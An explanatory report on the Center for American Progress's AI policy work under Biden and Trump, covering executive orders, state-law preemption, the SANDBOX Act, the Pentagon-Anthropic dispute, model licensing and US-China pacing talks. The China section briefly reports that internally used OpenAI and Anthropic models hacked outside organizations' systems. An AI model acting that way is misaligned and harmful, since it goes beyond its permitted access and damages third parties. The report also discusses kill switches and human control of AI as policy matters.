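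Much of the overlap is more simply explained by shared sources. Conner built the proposal around the Blueprint and the NIST framework, which both came from the Biden administration and would probably have been used in its later order anyway. Conner renewed the call for an order in the Center for American Progress' *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023), published on May 4 as Vice President Kamala Harris prepared to meet the heads of four AI companies. CAP updated the column the same day because the White House had just announced, among other things, upcoming guidance on agencies' use of AI. The announcement came only nine days after Conner's report, so work on the guidance had probably begun before the report was published. Congress had also passed laws in 2020 and 2022 on the government's use of AI.

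Others had made similar requests. In comments to the White House in July 2023, Shahi and Conner (2023) noted that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had brought together over 60 civil rights groups that wanted the Blueprint to be binding. Four members of the federal AI advisory committee had asked the government to base its work on a framework like the Blueprint, and the full committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework or something similar.

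The evidence of influence would be stronger if the order contained an idea distinctive to CAP. The White House council comes closest, as the one recommendation that Biden adopted almost as written, but presidents often create councils to coordinate agencies, and Conner modeled this one on two that Biden had already set up. The proposal to amend Executive Order 12866 was more unusual, but Biden did not adopt it. CAP may have helped make the political case for an order, but the order's text gives little reason to think that CAP shaped its contents.

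### A wider agenda

In August 2023 the team published *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner 2023), an expanded version of its July comments. Megan Shahi, the team's director, and Conner wanted Congress to put the Blueprint's principles on safe systems and discrimination into law. The law would combine specific bans with broad principles, as in the 2021 plan. Companies would need government approval before deploying AI for the highest-risk purposes. Congress might also require AI systems to have a technical "kill switch", or let the president temporarily take a dangerous system off the market.

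The strategy also proposed a job guarantee for workers displaced by AI and a study of whether AI's electricity use would undermine the country's climate goals for 2030 and 2050. It called for limits on the use of AI in running elections. CAP followed the strategy with two reports, one in September 2023 on technology and elections and one in February 2024 on companies that develop and deploy generative AI.

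The team's most detailed work on agencies' existing authority came in June 2024. The Trump administration had told agencies in 2020 to list their powers over AI, but only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have responded in detail. Biden's order did not require a full list, so CAP compiled a partial one with Governing for Impact, an organization that works on federal regulation. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* made more than 80 recommendations for the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and housing and financial regulators.

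### How a 1970 law could cover AI at work

A warehouse might buy software that tracks and scores its workers, then fire a worker whose score is low. No federal law deals specifically with such software. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for regulating credit reports, also covers reports that companies use for "employment purposes", which include deciding whether to promote, reassign or keep an employee.

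The Center for American Progress argued that a company selling this kind of software could count as a consumer reporting agency, the legal category that includes credit bureaus. Without action by Congress, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which interprets the act, could issue guidance to that effect, add such companies to its list of reporting agencies, and make clear that employers who used the software also had duties.

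The bureau took a similar position four months later, in guidance that JD Supra, a legal news site, dates to October 24, 2024. The CFPB told employers that the act applied when they used outside companies' reports on workers, including AI-generated scores. In the warehouse example, the employer would need the worker's consent to obtain the score and would have to be open about the data behind the firing, and the worker could dispute any mistakes. The bureau may have reached this view without CAP's help, but its guidance shows that a regulator could accept CAP's reading of the law. The approach leaves a gap, because the act would probably not cover an employer that built its own tracking software.

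### The limits of executive action

When Conner's report came out, Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* raised the objection that lasting rules would need Congress. Conner replied that CAP would urge lawmakers both to pass new laws and to press the administration to use its existing powers. The objection proved correct for the order itself, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

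Using old statutes carries a different risk, because a court may decide that an agency has stretched the law too far. For 40 years, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The June 2024 report predicted that the Supreme Court would limit or end the doctrine, and the court overturned it on June 28. The Center for American Progress had argued that such a ruling would make close study of the statutes more important. The report also acknowledged that it had not assessed how each recommendation would fare in court, and that some might not be worth pursuing.

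Days after the ruling, Rachael Klarman, who runs Governing for Impact, and Conner conceded in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (2024) that executive action would not be enough. They still defended it because agencies could start immediately, while waiting for Congress was "a fool's errand". Researchers at CSET, a technology and security center at Georgetown University, also favored using agencies' existing powers in the near term. They thought agencies could respond faster that way and use their knowledge of the industries they regulated.

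That defense is more convincing for some of the recommendations than for others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act explicitly mentions employment, so applying it to workers' scores is only a modest step. Klarman and Conner also suggested that regulators designate the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "systemically important financial market utilities", which would put them under Federal Reserve supervision. Congress created that category after the 2008 financial crisis for systems that transfer, clear or settle payments and other financial transactions. A court that no longer had to defer to regulators could easily decide that renting out servers falls outside it, even though banks depend heavily on cloud computing.

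## AI work under the second Trump administration

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. The team had spent almost two years urging the White House and federal agencies to use their powers over AI, but Trump wanted them to do less. Later that month he signed an order meant to remove "barriers to American leadership in artificial intelligence", according to Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. Much of the team's work since then has opposed plans from Trump and Republicans in Congress.

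At first, only part of the team's work concerned AI. In mid-2025, the newest items on its *Technology Policy* web page included an article on the secrecy of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, another on public companies not complying with the TikTok ban, and the April statement on privacy law. The three items about AI all criticized the same provision of a budget bill.

### The ban on state AI laws

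The provision, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed, would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their own AI regulations for ten years. Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their 2025 tax and spending bill. They were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority but allows only budget matters, so Cruz had a reason to tie the ban to funding. The bill included an extra $500 million for broadband, and states that accepted federal broadband funds would have to suspend their AI laws.

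Shahi objected that the money could be a windfall for Musk's satellite internet company, Starlink, and that the condition turned a program for building public infrastructure against the states. Alvarez pointed out that the latest Senate draft also contained a separate ban covering every state, so a state could not keep its laws by refusing the broadband money.

In the last of the three articles, Alvarez and Conner urged senators to remove the provision because it would block state laws on AI-related crimes and the use of AI in health care decisions. California, for example, requires health care providers that use chatbots to tell patients when they are not talking to a human, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The bill offered no federal AI rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

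The Senate removed the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. CAP had opposed the ban, as had many others, including the AI company Anthropic. The margin was so wide that no single organization can claim much of the credit.

### The case for one national standard

Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order required the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named Colorado's and California's laws as the most likely targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to pass one that would override the states.

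In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

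Supporters of a single standard argue that a company offering the same model across the country should not have to follow different rules in each state. Londono (2026) made this case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an assessment of an AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono thought a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. Londono argued that experience with earlier digital technologies had shown that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

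CAP's main reply, that states must stay free to act when Congress does not, worked well against the 2025 ban but is less effective against the House draft, which would put some federal duties on developers. The draft is also narrower than the ban. California's chatbot rule would probably survive because it governs how providers use AI, not how companies develop it. An Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models (the most capable AI models) starting in January 2028 seems more at risk.

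### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz's other major AI proposal, the SANDBOX Act, would loosen federal rules. For example, federal rules require lenders to explain why they turned down a loan applicant, but some AI models that lenders might use to make these decisions are too hard to understand for them to give a good explanation. The Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing that requirement, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

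Under the bill, which Cruz introduced in September 2025, a company in that position could ask for a waiver. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the bill, the company would automatically get a waiver for up to two years if the agency did not act within 90 days, and extensions could bring the total to ten years. The group said the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could overrule a refusal.

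Cruz said the SANDBOX Act would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within guardrails for safety and accountability, as quoted in IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. In September 2026, Alvarez and Conner responded in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which called the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

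The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would allow broad waivers. A product qualifies if it contains any AI system, even as one component. The rules that could be waived include agency guidance and rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. CAP's June 2024 report had called for agencies to apply these kinds of rules to AI, so the bill could undo that strategy even under a president who supported it.

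The bill as written would leave state laws in place, but Alliance for the Future, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, praised it for helping to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the team took up a dispute over who should limit the government's use of AI. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would probably force defense contractors to stop using its products in their work for the Pentagon. The government had previously used that process only against foreign companies such as Huawei. Officials also considered using the Defense Production Act to make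 Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

Conner responded on February 26 in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026). He pointed out the two threats contradicted each other, because Claude could not be both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and too important for it to do without. He also thought a company's terms of service were a poor way to restrain a government. Anthropic could see very little of what officials did with Claude on classified networks. The public learned that the military had used Claude in planning the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only because someone told the press.

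For those reasons, Conner wanted Congress to go beyond defending Anthropic and write limits on the government's use of AI into law. He also asked the armed services committees to hold hearings and obtain the contracts. In March he returned to the subject in *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*, an article in The UnPopulist that called for legislation against unconstitutional uses of AI. By then Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Duffy recounted in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

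Daniel Castro of ITIF, the think tank that had argued against special rules for large companies, also called for Congress to step in. He asked who should set the limits on military AI. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarized his warning that the Pentagon's threats would turn a contract negotiation into something more serious. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to DOD on AI Vendor Intimidation* cites Conner's article in a footnote that misspells his name.

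### A voluntary framework or a license?

Anthropic was soon in another conflict with the government. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that officials began to treat advanced AI as a security problem. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order focused on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, whereas Biden's had dealt with safety more generally. It explicitly states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

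Conner argued on August 6, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the government had created such a requirement in practice. He relied on four events:

- On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use.
- On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. It told the government who they were.
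- On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it.

Conner wrote that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He thought OpenAI had agreed to the delay partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

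Others called this licensing before Conner did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, used similar words on June 26, and the journalist Lee (2026) did so three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The events are good evidence that the government controlled when the public got these particular models, but weaker evidence about the framework, because officials had not finished writing it when they intervened.

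The administration describes the framework as voluntary. Its stated purpose is to let developers work out with the government whether a model is covered, and to set rules for giving officials access up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order makes the tests of a model's hacking abilities classified and does not require the government to publish the framework.

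People briefed at the White House leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, which developers don't release for others to download. To be covered, a model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either. Several officials from across the administration share the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

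Conner's main worry about the secrecy was favoritism. Without public rules, he wrote, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to what a model will say. Conner had no evidence that any of this had happened, but based his concern on the administration's record of punishing critics, including its treatment of Anthropic. A columnist at Semafor thought critics were reading too much into the secrecy, since the government did not yet have much of a testing process to hide. That may be true, but it doesn't address the concern about favoritism.

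CAP accepted government control over dangerous models in principle. The team's 2023 strategy had called for government approval of the highest-risk uses of AI. In the August article, Conner conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he wanted Congress to define the power. Under his proposal, a president could restrict a model temporarily, but would have to disclose the decision and would face review by the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it.

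In September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued for more information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

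### Pacing AI development with China

In 2023 Conner opposed a six-month pause in training advanced AI systems. By September 2026 he was asking the United States and China to discuss slowing AI development. He wrote CAP's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with Damian Murphy, who leads its national security work, and Jonathan Fritz, a China specialist.

They were reacting partly to events that summer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they used internally had hacked outside organizations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". American and Chinese officials were expected to discuss AI later in September, before President Xi Jinping visited Washington.

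Conner, Murphy and Fritz proposed five results for those talks. The two governments would set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems and agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" rather than ordinary commercial competition. They would also create a working group on pacing that included officials, scientists and companies, and publish their latest research on keeping AI systems under human control. Trump and Xi would issue a joint statement on the risk of losing that control.

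A post by China's state broadcaster used the phrase "genuine security threat," which the three saw as a possible opening. They wanted a narrow definition at first, since a broad one would encourage each country to present its complaints about chips or copied models as safety issues. They also thought that publishing safety research could benefit the United States even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use it to make their models easier to control, which would make Americans safer too.

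Critics doubted that China would negotiate in good faith or that anyone could verify an agreement. The three replied that talks required self-interest rather than trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing had reason to fear that an American company would rush to release one. This is a plausible reason for China to want information about American safety practices, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow its own companies, which the party probably believes it can control.

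In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had made a more modest proposal for technical experts to exchange good practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. They pointed to a 2024 meeting in Geneva that had stalled. CAP proposed starting with some of the same technical cooperation, but as preparation for possible limits on development.

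Two days before CAP's report came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". Conner had made much the same argument about competing companies in 2023, but he and his coauthors now treated competition as the reason to negotiate, because neither country would slow down alone.

They still did not ask for a pause. "Neither government has to agree that frontier AI should be paused," they wrote, but both should have "real options" if human control began to fail. They left the working group to develop those options. Conner had also objected in 2023 that a pause would be of little use without a plan for what to do next, and that objection applies to this report. The working group could produce such a plan, but the three gave no example of a limit that the two countries could verify.

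The September summit did not produce what CAP had asked for. In an October 1 scorecard, Fritz and Michael Clark concluded that the administration had failed to secure a meaningful win on AI, according to CAP's summary.

### How much of the work is now about AI

The table gives a rough measure of the change by counting items in CAP's listings that mention AI in the title or summary. The first three rows come from the team's own page, and the last row covers publications by Conner, Shahi or Alvarez in a wider CAP listing.

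| Items | Number | Naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Featured publications from 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| Newest items, April–June 2024 | 12 | 9 |
| Newest items, mid-2025 | 7 | 3 |
| Publications, August–October 2026 | 6 | 5 |

These samples are small, and CAP chose what to feature and list. The June report on agencies' powers and its five fact sheets make up six of the nine AI items for 2024, which inflates that year's figure. The last row may miss work on other subjects. Even so, the low figure for 2025 suggests that the team turned back to other subjects when Trump returned, rather than moving steadily toward AI after 2023. By the second half of 2026, it was again publishing mostly on AI.

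The one 2026 item that did not name AI was a comment to the FTC on personalized pricing, in which companies use data about customers to decide what to charge them. A companion report published six days earlier covered AI's role in the practice. The team was still seeking agency action under Trump, and in the comment Shahi and two coauthors asked the commission to limit harmful uses of personal data as well as require companies to disclose them.

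CAP staff who work on labor, economic, and defense policy have also taken up AI. Aurelia Glass argued in October 2026 that workers facing AI need sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one employer at a time. Bobby Kogan and Jared Bernstein warned in June against counting on AI to solve the national debt. Allison McManus asked Congress in October to include limits on military AI in the annual defense authorization bill, which could write Conner's request from the Anthropic dispute into law.
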